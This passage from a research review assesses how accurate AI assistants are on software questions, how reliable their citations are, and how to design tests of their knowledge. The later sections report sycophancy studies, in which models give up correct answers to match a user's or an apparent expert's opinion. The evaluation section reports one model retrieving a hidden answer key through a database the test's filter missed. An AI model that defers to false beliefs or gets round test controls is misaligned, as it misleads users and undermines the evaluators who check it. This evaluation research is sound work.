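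Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and were easy to read, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, though with 12 participants they could have detected only a very strong one.

The participants knew they were judging correctness, so programmers in a hurry may well miss more errors. Experts also leave parts of answers unchecked. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts assessing answers to scholarly questions set out to check the citations, and others came across false ones by accident.

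### Accepted answers as an answer key

Many studies use the accepted forum answer as the answer key, which is convenient but unreliable. In the Purdue study, 48% of ChatGPT's answers were correct, but only 22% were consistent with the accepted ones. A grader who required a match would therefore have marked more than half of the correct answers wrong (at least 26% of all answers).

A study of privacy questions found the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow*, Delile, Radel and colleagues (2023) showed annotators with privacy expertise 82 pairs of answers without saying which came from ChatGPT. The human answer in each pair was the accepted one or, if none had been accepted, the one with the most votes. The two answers agreed in 46 pairs. In the other 36, the annotators judged the forum answer more accurate 15 times and ChatGPT's 12 times, and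 were undecided on nine. ChatGPT would have scored 56% if the forum answers had been treated as correct, but the annotators considered its answer at least as accurate in 71% of the pairs. However, the annotators often disagreed with each other (kappas between 0.26 and 0.41).

The person who asked may also have accepted the weaker of two replies. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators who saw only the text of two competing answers agreed with the site's choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Answers can also be out of date. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) estimated that 58% of obsolete answers were already obsolete when posted, and found that users updated only about a fifth.

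### Similarity is not correctness

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, put 768 questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and to LLaMA-2-7b, a small open model from Meta. They used software to measure how closely each reply resembled the accepted Stack Overflow answer, and called this similarity "reliability". On a scale where 1 is the closest match, ChatGPT averaged 0.642 and LLaMA 0.617.

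Two of the paper's examples show why this score doesn't measure correctness. A user wanted Java code to list the keys in a table whose values were empty. LLaMA's code listed the empty values instead, which is useless, but it scored 0.89 because it looked so much like the right solution. Another user asked how to export a fillable PDF form from a reporting tool. ChatGPT correctly replied that this was impossible, as the accepted answer did, but added alternatives and scored 0.10.

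The researchers also asked the two models to rate how close the answers were in meaning. LLaMA rated 7% of them as having low similarity and ChatGPT 22%, while the researcher who checked a sample by hand put the figure at about 44%. ChatGPT's ratings were not very consistent when it was asked three times.

Da Silva and colleagues nevertheless describe ChatGPT's performance in their study as better than the 52% error rate found at Purdue. About 85% of its answers scored above 0.5 for similarity to the accepted answer. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, and the results differ because the studies measured different things, since an answer can easily resemble the accepted one and still contain an error.

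### Newer models, different tests

In two 2026 studies, people set the standard for judging newer models. Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 questions about specific lines of code in open-source projects for *RubberDuckBench* and tested 20 models on them. Three researchers developed a marking scheme for each question, and each scheme took 12 hours of work on average. An answer starts with full marks and loses points for faults, more for false information than for omissions.

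One question is about two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ table that behave differently when the entry is missing. An answer that presents missing entries as an important risk loses two of the seven points, because the program in the question never looks up a missing entry. A C++ manual would support the warning, so a grader who checked each statement out of context would miss the fault.

With partial credit, Grok 4 scored highest at 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 68.5% and GPT-5 at 67.8%. Even the best models gave completely correct answers to at most two of the 15 questions (13%) across all trials. On average, 58.3% of a model's responses contained false information.

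The newest study, *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers hardware description languages, which engineers use to describe digital circuits in code. It divided 363 Stack Overflow questions among GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience compared the replies with the accepted answers.

| Judgement | Models | Human answers |
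|---|---|---|
| Fully covers the accepted answer | 50.7% | – |
| Partly covers it | 41.3% | – |
| Misses it completely | 7.7% | – |
| Redundant, for example with overlapping solutions | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Verbose | 69.1% | 5.8% |
| Easier to read | 58.3% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues warn that partial coverage is not an error, since a question may have several good solutions. Coverage can also make a model look more useful than it is. A reply that lists five fixes is more likely to include the accepted one, but the developer still has to work out which one to use. By an automatic count, the models gave four solutions per question on average, and GPT-5.4 gave between five and six. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have affected their ratings, and most questions were judged by only one engineer.

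### No trend in the error rate

Read carelessly, the main figures suggest that assistants hardly improved between 2023 and 2026.

| Study | Models | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Answers with any error | 52% |
| Mohammed and colleagues | 20 models, including GPT-5 | Responses with false information | 58% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and three others | Answers that don't fully cover the accepted one | 49% |

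These figures can't show a trend, because the questions and the definition of failure changed along with the models. Mohammed and colleagues chose questions that require reasoning about a particular project, while most Stack Overflow questions can be answered without that context. Hu and colleagues did not measure correctness, and their questions were older than the models, which may have been trained on the accepted answers. By contrast, almost half of the Purdue questions were newer than ChatGPT. Verbosity fell from 77% to 69%, but the subject and the raters were different.

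The only direct comparison used only 21 questions. Kabir and colleagues chose them at random from those GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and GPT-4 answered six correctly. If GPT-4 also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had got right, its error rate on the full set would be about 37% (0.52 × 15/21). Any new mistakes would raise that figure. The Purdue labels and rules are public, so a team could repeat the study on a current model, preferably with new questions added.

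Such a rerun would still reveal little about general claims, because most of these questions concern a piece of code or a tool. Readers can often check those answers by running something, as all 12 participants in the Purdue study did at least once. They can't run a program to find out whether strong code ownership leads to better quality, so a fluent but wrong reply about it may be even harder to catch.

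## The sources assistants give, and what supplied evidence changes

A developer who can't test a general claim by running code can still ask an assistant for its sources. Four checks show how much a source is worth:

1. **Given:** the assistant names something that another person could look up. "Research has shown" doesn't count.
2. **Real:** the paper or page exists, or once did.
3. **Relevant:** it deals with the subject of the question.
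4. **Supporting:** it backs the statement it accompanies. A paper on static typing can be real and relevant and still have found no benefit.

Software can do the first two checks in seconds, but the last requires careful reading, so few studies do it. An answer can also be right without any source. All five assistants in Brown and Cusati's study accepted that code review improves quality, a claim that good research supports, but at least three gave no source.

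### Sources for the 17 claims

Brown and Cusati found no evidence in 64 of the 85 replies. Of the other 21, Blackbox AI wrote 17, Claude two and Gemini two. The four from Claude and Gemini mention only unnamed research, and one of Gemini's has a reference number with no matching reference, so on a strict reading only Blackbox AI gave sources.

It gave 162 of them, or nine to ten per reply.

| Type of source | Number | Share |
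|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 46 | 28% |
| Posts on question-and-answer sites | 37 | 23% |
| Research papers | 31 | 19% |
| Tutorials, documentation and other training material | 26 | 16% |
| Social media posts | 16 | 10% |
| Industry reports | 3 | 2% |
| Code examples that the assistant wrote itself | 3 | 2% |

The figure of 31 research papers includes repeat mentions of the same paper. In the first version of the study, Brown and Cusati describe four links to one paper, the reanalysis of the GitHub data by Berger and colleagues. One of the four led to a discussion on the forum Hacker News. Four other mentions were of the Microsoft survey that the claims came from. Excluding these repeats and the survey leaves at most 24 papers for 17 claims.

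The survey probably turned up because the questions repeated its wording almost exactly, so a search would tend to find it. It is a real paper on the right subject, but for a claim such as "code reviews improve software quality", its data show only that the claim is popular.

Brown and Cusati call the reanalysis correct evidence for Blackbox AI's "yes" to the claim that quality depends on the programming language. The paper is highly relevant, but it found only a few small effects and gives a plain "yes" little support. Brown and Cusati recorded whether evidence was present but did not assess its quality, so nobody knows how many of the 162 sources would pass the fourth check.

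They suggest that the sources may have helped Blackbox AI to its high score. Claude got the same score without a single link.

### "How did you arrive at your answer?"

When Brown and Cusati put this question after each reply, the assistants mentioned research 51 times, their own reasoning 49 times and their training data 48 times, often giving more than one of these together. ChatGPT mentioned research for 13 claims, although none of its 17 original answers had named a source. Copilot mentioned training data every time, but everything a language model writes depends on its training data, so this doesn't explain any particular answer.

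Such accounts are weak evidence of how an assistant produced its answer. A language model has no record of which training documents shaped a given sentence. When asked to explain an answer, it generates new text that fits the conversation, and "my response is informed by research" fits almost any confident answer. In explaining its reply on distributed teams, Gemini wrote that it had included a reference to a relevant study, but the reply contained no such reference. It then offered search queries for finding sources. If an assistant searches the web, a log of the pages it opened is much better evidence than its own description.

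Brown and Cusati also report that answers were more accurate when the explanation mentioned research. They counted mentions of research in 36 of the 55 "yes" answers (65%) and 14 of the 31 others (45%). Even if all the replies were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Because "yes" was always correct, the gap may only mean that assistants mention research more often when they agree with a claim.

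### Links to pages that never existed

In March 2023, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard for the web addresses of the sources behind their answers about security misconceptions. ChatGPT, which had no web access, produced 946 links. Bard refused every request but sometimes included sources unasked, 66 in all. The researchers tried each link and counted it as invalid if it failed and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no saved copy.

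*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied almost the same test to ten products with web search. The table shows six of them below the two from 2023.

| Product | Links | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023, no web access | 946 | 67.7% |
| Bard, 2023 | 66 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% |
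| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% |

Web access probably explains most of the improvement on ChatGPT's figure, though the two studies used different questions. Without web access, a model can only write an address that looks plausible. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these dead links may once have worked.

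Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invent links more often than ordinary search assistants (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight search assistants. How often links are invented seems to depend more on the particular product than on its type.

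They also asked somewhat newer models questions from 32 academic and professional fields. 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, as did 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures include both invented links and links to real pages that had gone offline.

This problem is easy to fix with a link-checking tool. When the researchers gave one to the three models and let them correct their own citations, the share of links known to be dead fell below 1% for each. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept giving links the tool had flagged.

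### Real pages that don't back the answer

A working link may still be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues judged 82% of ChatGPT's working links and 56% of Bard's to be relevant. Given how many links worked, this means about 26% of all ChatGPT's links and 44% of all Bard's both worked and were relevant.

They then read pages that the products had cited alongside wrong answers. About a tenth of these pages contained false information, which might have misled anyone. About a quarter contained correct information that the answer contradicted. For example, ChatGPT confirmed the claim that a browser's private mode deletes bookmarks, but according to the Mozilla help page it linked to, bookmarks are kept. ChatGPT could not have opened that page and had produced the answer and a plausible address separately.

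Answer engines are supposed to prevent this by searching first and writing from what they find. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, audited three of them, Perplexity, Bing Copilot and You.com, with 303 questions. They split each answer into statements and had GPT-4o judge, for every statement and every listed source, whether the page supported the statement. This gives two measures:

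unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose page supports the statement / all citations

About a quarter of Bing Copilot's statements, and about 30% of You.com's and Perplexity's, had no support in any listed source. About two thirds of Bing Copilot's and You.com's citations supported the statements they were attached to, compared with less than half of Perplexity's. The engines often cited one page for a statement when a different page in their list supported it, so a reader who follows the citation won't find the evidence there.

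GPT-4o's verdicts correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62), so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also describe the products as of August 2024. Later figures from Rao and colleagues don't update them, because that team tested only whether links work.

Few readers would notice a bad citation. In a user study with 21 participants, Venkit and colleagues found that people clicked on about one source per question with an answer engine and about four with Google. They also clicked on an average of only 0.5 sources when a question was phrased to favour their own opinion, compared with 1.7 when it was phrased against it. A developer who already believes in static typing may therefore be the least likely to open a paper that an assistant cites on the subject.

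### Fact-checking with the verdict supplied

If assistants choose sources badly, someone else could supply the sources instead. The largest test of this idea concerns political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated on its six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

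They scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of the label that were right, and recall (R) is the share of statements with that label that the model found. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels, with a maximum of 1.

In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. Versions that reason before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, picked automatically for their similarity to the statement, raised scores by 233% on average. The best model went from 0.27 to 0.90.

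But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the one for the statement in question was among them 98% of the time, so a program that picked it out and copied the verdict would have been right almost every time. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models didn't need to reason from the evidence to reach a verdict.

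Web search sometimes worked the same way. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.50 with search, and 46% of its replies linked to the PolitiFact article that settled the question. The Gemini models with search gave almost no links and did worse than those without. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and most of the statements were even older, so the study doesn't show how well search works on claims nobody has checked.

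A software company could build a similar database of claims with a graded verdict on each, and an assistant would probably report those verdicts well. People would first have to read the research and grade the claims.

### ResearchBot

One team has built a system that looks up software research for developers. Farzanepour, Rajeev and colleagues (2024), in *ResearchBot*, describe a chatbot that works in four steps:

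1. GPT-4 turns the developer's question into search keywords.
2. CrossRef, a database of scholarly publications, returns the 15 most relevant papers that have abstracts.
3. The program sorts them by how often other papers have cited them.
4. GPT-4 writes an answer from the abstracts, with links to the papers.

The researchers, who include Brown, compared ResearchBot with GPT-4o, Gemini and GitHub Copilot on 50 questions from Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a forum about development practice. All 50 of ResearchBot's answers cited scholarly work, and none of the other products' answers did. Six of Gemini's answers contained at least one invalid link.

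ResearchBot was instructed to cite papers, so its perfect score shows that it followed instructions. The links came from a database, so invented ones are unlikely. Farzanepour and colleagues report no figures on whether the cited papers were relevant or supported the answers.

They measured the quality of 100 answers by their similarity to the forum's most upvoted reply. One program gave an average score of 0.92 and another gave 0.66, where 1 is the closest match. Similarity scores have the usual problems, and this measure also works against the tool's purpose. If research contradicts what most developers believe, an answer that reports the research correctly will score lower because it differs from the popular reply.

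The design also does little to help when papers conflict. An abstract seldom reveals faults in the data. Sorting by citations favours older work, because a paper from 2014 has had five more years to collect citations than a critique from 2019. ResearchBot can find research on a question, but nobody has tested whether it can tell a sound study from a flawed one.

### Can models weigh conflicting studies?

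Medicine has better tests of this because Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes thousands of systematic reviews that can serve as answer keys. Its reviewers also rate the certainty of the evidence from high to very low, using a scale called GRADE.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, so the models didn't have to search for evidence. They asked 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and they still weren't sceptical enough when asked to grade each study's quality first.

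DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% when none did. Reviewers may reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for example when several small trials each report a benefit but all have the same flaw. Polzak and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models trust weak studies too readily. However, part of the drop comes from how they measured agreement. They counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the review's conclusion from that study alone, so the 41% comes from questions that the same model had already got wrong with each study separately.

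*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) found a similar weakness using 81 meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. Even when given the right studies, the best model wrote conclusions that scored 3.17 out of 5. When the supplied evidence was factually wrong, all the models wrote fluent, false conclusions based on it. A model given only the 2014 GitHub study might likewise repeat its mistaken result for TypeScript.

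Two other tests make the models search for sources themselves, one with the finished review available and the other with it hidden. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open-weight models, running on a laptop, 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched two medical databases and read abstracts. The scoring includes some of the source checks. A correct direction of effect earns three points, while citing a source that the model invented or never retrieved loses six. The program checks citations against a log of what the model retrieved.

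With the review available, the models scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. On 40 of the questions, Gumus also hid the review and everything published after its literature search ended, and the scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. When the review was available, answers failed 2.3% of the time if the model had read it and 29.8% if the model never retrieved it. Some of that gap may be because reviews on awkward questions are harder to find.

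When models had the review available, their most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. In 78% of these cases the wording was too strong, such as a plain statement where the evidence justified only "may". A model can therefore find the right review, report the direction of its finding correctly and still mislead the reader about how certain that finding is.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a larger test on the open web, with a benchmark of more than 9,000 Cochrane questions and eight leading models and research agents. They scored answers fact by fact for precision and for coverage of the reviewers' conclusions (recall), and lowered precision for contradictions:

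precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share contradicted)

If the review supports six of an answer's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored an F1 of only 0.337 with the review hidden. A true fact that the review doesn't mention also lowers the score, so this doesn't mean two thirds of the answer was false. Every system scored 0.02 to 0.17 higher when it could find the review. Consumer products, including Google's AI Overview, scored between 0.361 and 0.522 with the review available, and some of their answers contradicted it.

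Published answers are hard to hide from a model that can search. Jung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorised identifier to fetch a review's text from a database their filter had missed. An assistant with web search that was given the 17 claims today could find Brown and Cusati's paper and copy the answers.

Reviewers take an average of 67 weeks to complete a systematic review, so a model that has to do that work in minutes faces a much harder task than one that can find a finished review. Most claims about software have no graded review to find. If asked about static typing, an assistant with good search could quickly collect the GitHub study, the critique and both rebuttals, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each. Nobody seems to have tested whether assistants can do that with software research.

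## Designing a test that measures knowledge

In the revised version of *Exploring the Evidence-Based SE Beliefs of Generative AI Tools*, Brown and Cusati (2024) suggest that later studies cover more models and more claims. But a larger test of the same design would still reward an assistant for saying yes. To measure knowledge, the test needs changes at almost every stage, from choosing the claims to storing the replies. Researchers have tried most of these changes separately, but nobody seems to have combined them in a test of software claims.

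### Choosing the claims

The tester starts with systematic reviews published up to a fixed date and lists every claim they reach a conclusion on. Polzak and colleagues also built their medical test from reviews. A review gathers the studies on a question, so the answer doesn't depend on which paper the tester knows. Using reviews saves less work in software than in medicine, because few software reviews grade the strength of their evidence. Two people therefore need to grade each claim independently as supported, contradicted, mixed or untested, and leave out any claim they can't agree on.

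The next step is to draw claims at random within each grade. A tester who picks them by hand will tend to pick famous ones, which an assistant can often get right by repeating popular opinion. Using equal numbers of supported, contradicted and mixed claims also limits how well an assistant can score by always giving the same answer. An assistant that always hedged would have scored 58% when seven of the 12 scored claims were mixed, but any constant answer scores 33% with equal thirds. Untested claims are riskier to include, because a single overlooked study can make the answer key wrong.

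Claims are most informative when developers' opinions conflict with research, as with the claim about late fixes, because the answer shows which of the two the assistant followed. The tester should therefore record what developers think of each claim and report accuracy separately for those where opinion and research conflict.

Claims that research contradicts are the hardest to find, and the original 17 include none. A study that fails to show a benefit often finds no clear difference rather than harm, as the experiments on test-driven development did. Before seeing any replies, the tester has to decide whether such a result contradicts a claim of benefit or leaves it open. A reasonable rule is that it contradicts the claim only if the studies were large enough to rule out a benefit that would matter in practice.

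### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

A tester must specify four things before the claim "Test-driven development improves quality" can be answered reliably. The table specifies them using the experiments by Santos and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | In the vague version | In the testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Anyone | Developers new to the practice |
| Comparison | Not stated | Writing the tests after the code, in equally short cycles |
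| Outcome | "Quality" | Share of the researchers' own tests that the program passes |
| Date | Not stated | Studies published by the end of 2020 |

The experiments don't support the new claim: "When developers are new to test-driven development, writing each test before the code instead of after it, in equally short cycles, leads to programs that pass more of the researchers' tests."

Specifying the comparison matters most here, because an assistant that said yes to the vague version could have been correctly describing the older, favourable comparisons with the waterfall model. The date also matters, because without it a study from 2027 could make a right answer wrong.

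A drawback of narrow claims is that developers seldom ask such precise questions. The tester can also give the assistant the vague version without scoring the reply. A good reply would ask what the practice is being compared with.

Even careful writers produce many faulty items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google test made up of groups of similar questions that are easy for people. After people had tried the questions, 251 groups remained. A closer audit then removed 115, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. A tester who wants 100 good software claims should probably draft about 200.

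### Asking for the claim and its opposite

An assistant that agrees with everything will accept both a claim and its opposite, so the tester asks about each in a separate conversation. The strictest scoring gives credit only when both answers are right. On yes-or-no questions about supported claims, an assistant that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 25%. Either assistant would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which is easier to compare with earlier studies, so both scores are worth reporting.

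A claim can have two kinds of opposite. For "code reviews reduce defects", the reversal is "code reviews increase defects" and the negation is "code reviews do not reduce defects". If reviews made no difference, the claim and its reversal would both be false, and an assistant would be right to reject both. The answer key therefore needs a separate entry for each statement.

Reversing a claim is usually better than adding "not", which makes it unclear what "yes" and "no" mean. Braun also tried "Do you agree that..." and "Don't you agree that..." on the same legal texts. GPT-4o answered "no" to 58% of the English questions in the first form and 53% in the second. Answer options that state the full verdict, such as "research supports this", avoid the problem.

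People should write the opposite of each claim, because the software that Ejaz and colleagues used to delete phrases sometimes left a definition that was vaguer but still true. Replacing "fewer" with "more" reliably changes the meaning, and the two people who graded the original claim can check the reversed claim against the same studies.

### "Is it true?" and "What does the research show?"

The questions "Is this claim true?" and "What does the research show?" can have different right answers. An assistant might reasonably judge that early testing saves money and also report that the research on late fixes is mixed. If testers ask only whether the claim is true, they can't tell whether a "yes" reflects ignorance of the research or a considered judgement that goes beyond it.

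Only the question about research should count towards the evidence score. The tester can offer the four grades and "I don't know" as options, and decide in advance how much credit each kind of hedging gets. The tester can score the question about truth against expert consensus, or use it only to see how often the two answers differ.

Each question needs a new conversation, because an assistant may otherwise give an answer that fits its earlier replies. Vilar and colleagues asked each of their exam questions this way, with no memory carried over from the others.

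The wording must also avoid suggesting that the research favours one side. "What does research show about whether code reviews reduce defects?" is neutral, but "Research shows that code reviews reduce defects. Is that right?" attributes the claim to a credible source, which influences models' answers.

### How a stated opinion changes the answer

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how four models respond to such suggestions. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user's false belief. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence endorsing one of the answers, and the supposed source of the endorsement varied. They followed wrong suggestions from users, but followed them much more often from sources that seemed credible, such as an expert or a reference work. They also followed a source more often when the prompt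 gave it a better record of past accuracy.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so these are not error rates. Opus therefore resisted bad suggestions better but also ignored more good ones. Telling models not to defer to the user made them adopt fewer suggestions of both kinds, so adding that instruction to a test would do more than remove a bias.

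Small differences in phrasing also affect accuracy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using about 42,000 factual questions and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The most influential was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this phrasing cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. Claims about the user's own expertise made little difference.

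The drop for "we" may be partly an artefact because, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, a model asked what "we" think could be repeating what the user just said. The result still matters for software teams, whose members often write "we think" when they ask for advice.

A tester can measure this effect by asking each question in three ways: with no opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Two rates then describe the assistant:

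abandonment rate = right answers dropped after an incorrect opinion / all answers that were right without an opinion

correction rate = wrong answers fixed after a correct opinion / all answers that were wrong without an opinion

On science and technology questions, the models that Seo and colleagues tested had an average abandonment rate of 15.5% and a correction rate of 46.9%. They also dropped 6.4% of their right answers when the user's opinion was correct. Some of the 15.5% may therefore be a reaction to the prompt changing at all rather than deference to the user, which is a good reason to include the correct opinion as a control.

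An opinion can also move an assistant from a correct answer to an uncertain one. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that such a model has failed to keep its correct judgement, even though it has not adopted the false belief. On software claims, this would be a change from "research supports this" to "the evidence is mixed", and the tester should record it separately from a complete reversal.

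The main score should come from the questions that state no opinion. The abandonment and correction rates measure how the assistant behaves in conversation, and averaging them into the main score would obscure what it knows.

### Several runs and several wordings

A single reply doesn't show how often an assistant would give the same answer. To measure this, Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models 544 questions, six times each. The questions were arranged in 136 groups of four, and those in a group test the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

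For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four runs picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4) = C(c, 4) / 15

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. Multiplying this figure for the four questions in a group gives the group's consistency score. It estimates how often the model would get all 16 tries right.

Suppose a model answers three of the four questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It gave 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but its consistency score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

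The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% for consistency. If every try had the same chance of failing, whatever the question, 97% accuracy would give a consistency of about 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The actual average is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

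Scores are also more spread out for consistency than for single tries. Kelly and colleagues found a gap of 6.6 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on single tries and 29.4 points on consistency.

These percentages don't carry over to software claims, because the test included only questions that had made at least one model fail, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On the question groups without pictures, the nine most consistent models scored between 83% and 97%. The test's design can still be used for software claims. Asking about static typing in four wordings, six times each, would show whether an assistant reliably knows that the evidence is mixed, or says so only when the question uses a familiar phrase.

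Each question still needs to be repeated when the model runs at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that small numerical differences in the hardware can still change the output. Seo and colleagues did get identical replies in five runs of 268 questions, but they ran open-weight models on their own machines under strict controls. Identical replies to one wording also don't show how the model would answer another. Developers use chat products at their normal settings, so a test of those products should use those settings too.

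### How precise a score from 17 claims is

An assistant's score on 17 claims is an estimate of its accuracy on all similar claims. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that accuracy, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples.

The Wilson interval suits small tests. It includes every possible true accuracy p for which the observed score s would be unsurprising, meaning that the two differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors:

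|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of claims. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Blackbox AI and Claude each got 13 of the 17 claims right (76%) under the original key. The formula gives an interval of 0.716 ± 0.189, or about 53% to 90%. ChatGPT and Copilot each got nine right (53%), which gives an interval of 31% to 74%. The two intervals overlap by more than 20 percentage points, despite the large gap between the scores.

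A simpler formula, s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For 17 right answers out of 17, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the assistant never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval for the same score is 82% to 100%. Kelly and colleagues also used the Wilson interval to avoid this problem, because most of their models solved at least one question in every group.

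The calculation assumes that the claims are a random sample, but none of the original 17 was drawn at random. Sixteen came from a survey whose designers chose them for their interest to developers, and Brown and Cusati added the other one. The real uncertainty about other claims is therefore greater than the interval indicates. For someone who cares only about these 17, the interval isn't relevant, and the main uncertainty is whether the assistants would give the same replies again.

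Repeating the questions doesn't make up for having few claims. A tester who asked about each of 17 claims 100 times would have 1,700 replies. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about two points, which is too small because the test covers only 17 subjects. A claim, its opposite and all their wordings should count as one unit. Kelly and colleagues handled this with a bootstrap that drew whole groups at random many times, allowing repeats, and measured how much the score varied between draws.

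### Whether one assistant really did better

McNemar's test compares two assistants by pairing their answers to the same claims. It counts only the claims that one assistant got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't favour either one. Comparing the assistants' confidence intervals is a poor alternative because it ignores this pairing.

Under the original key, Claude was right and ChatGPT wrong on four claims: those about distributed teams, fixing defects, project experience and code comments. ChatGPT was never right where Claude was wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each of these four claims would be equally likely to favour either assistant, like a coin toss. The chance that all four would favour the same one is

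p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The calculation multiplies by 2 because either assistant could have come out ahead. A result this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight (0.125), well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is called "exact" because it counts the possible outcomes directly instead of using an approximation.

Copilot had the same total as ChatGPT, but its comparison with Claude is even weaker evidence of a difference in accuracy. Claude was right and Copilot wrong on five claims, and the reverse was true on the claim about experienced programmers. If each assistant was equally likely to be the correct one on these six claims, the probability of a split at least this uneven is 2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶, or about 0.22.

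Neither result shows that the assistants were equally good. Even if the same assistant did better on every claim where the two differed, they would have to differ on at least six claims for the p-value to fall below 0.05 (2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03). A test with 17 claims can therefore detect only very large differences.

The number of claims needed for a margin of error m around an expected accuracy p is roughly

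n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If an assistant's accuracy is near 75%, measuring it to within five points at 95% confidence requires about 290 claims (3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025). With 100 claims, the margin is about 8.5 points.

Finding a small difference between two assistants takes more. Suppose one is right and the other wrong on 10% of claims, and the reverse happens on 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point lead, a tester needs about

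n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

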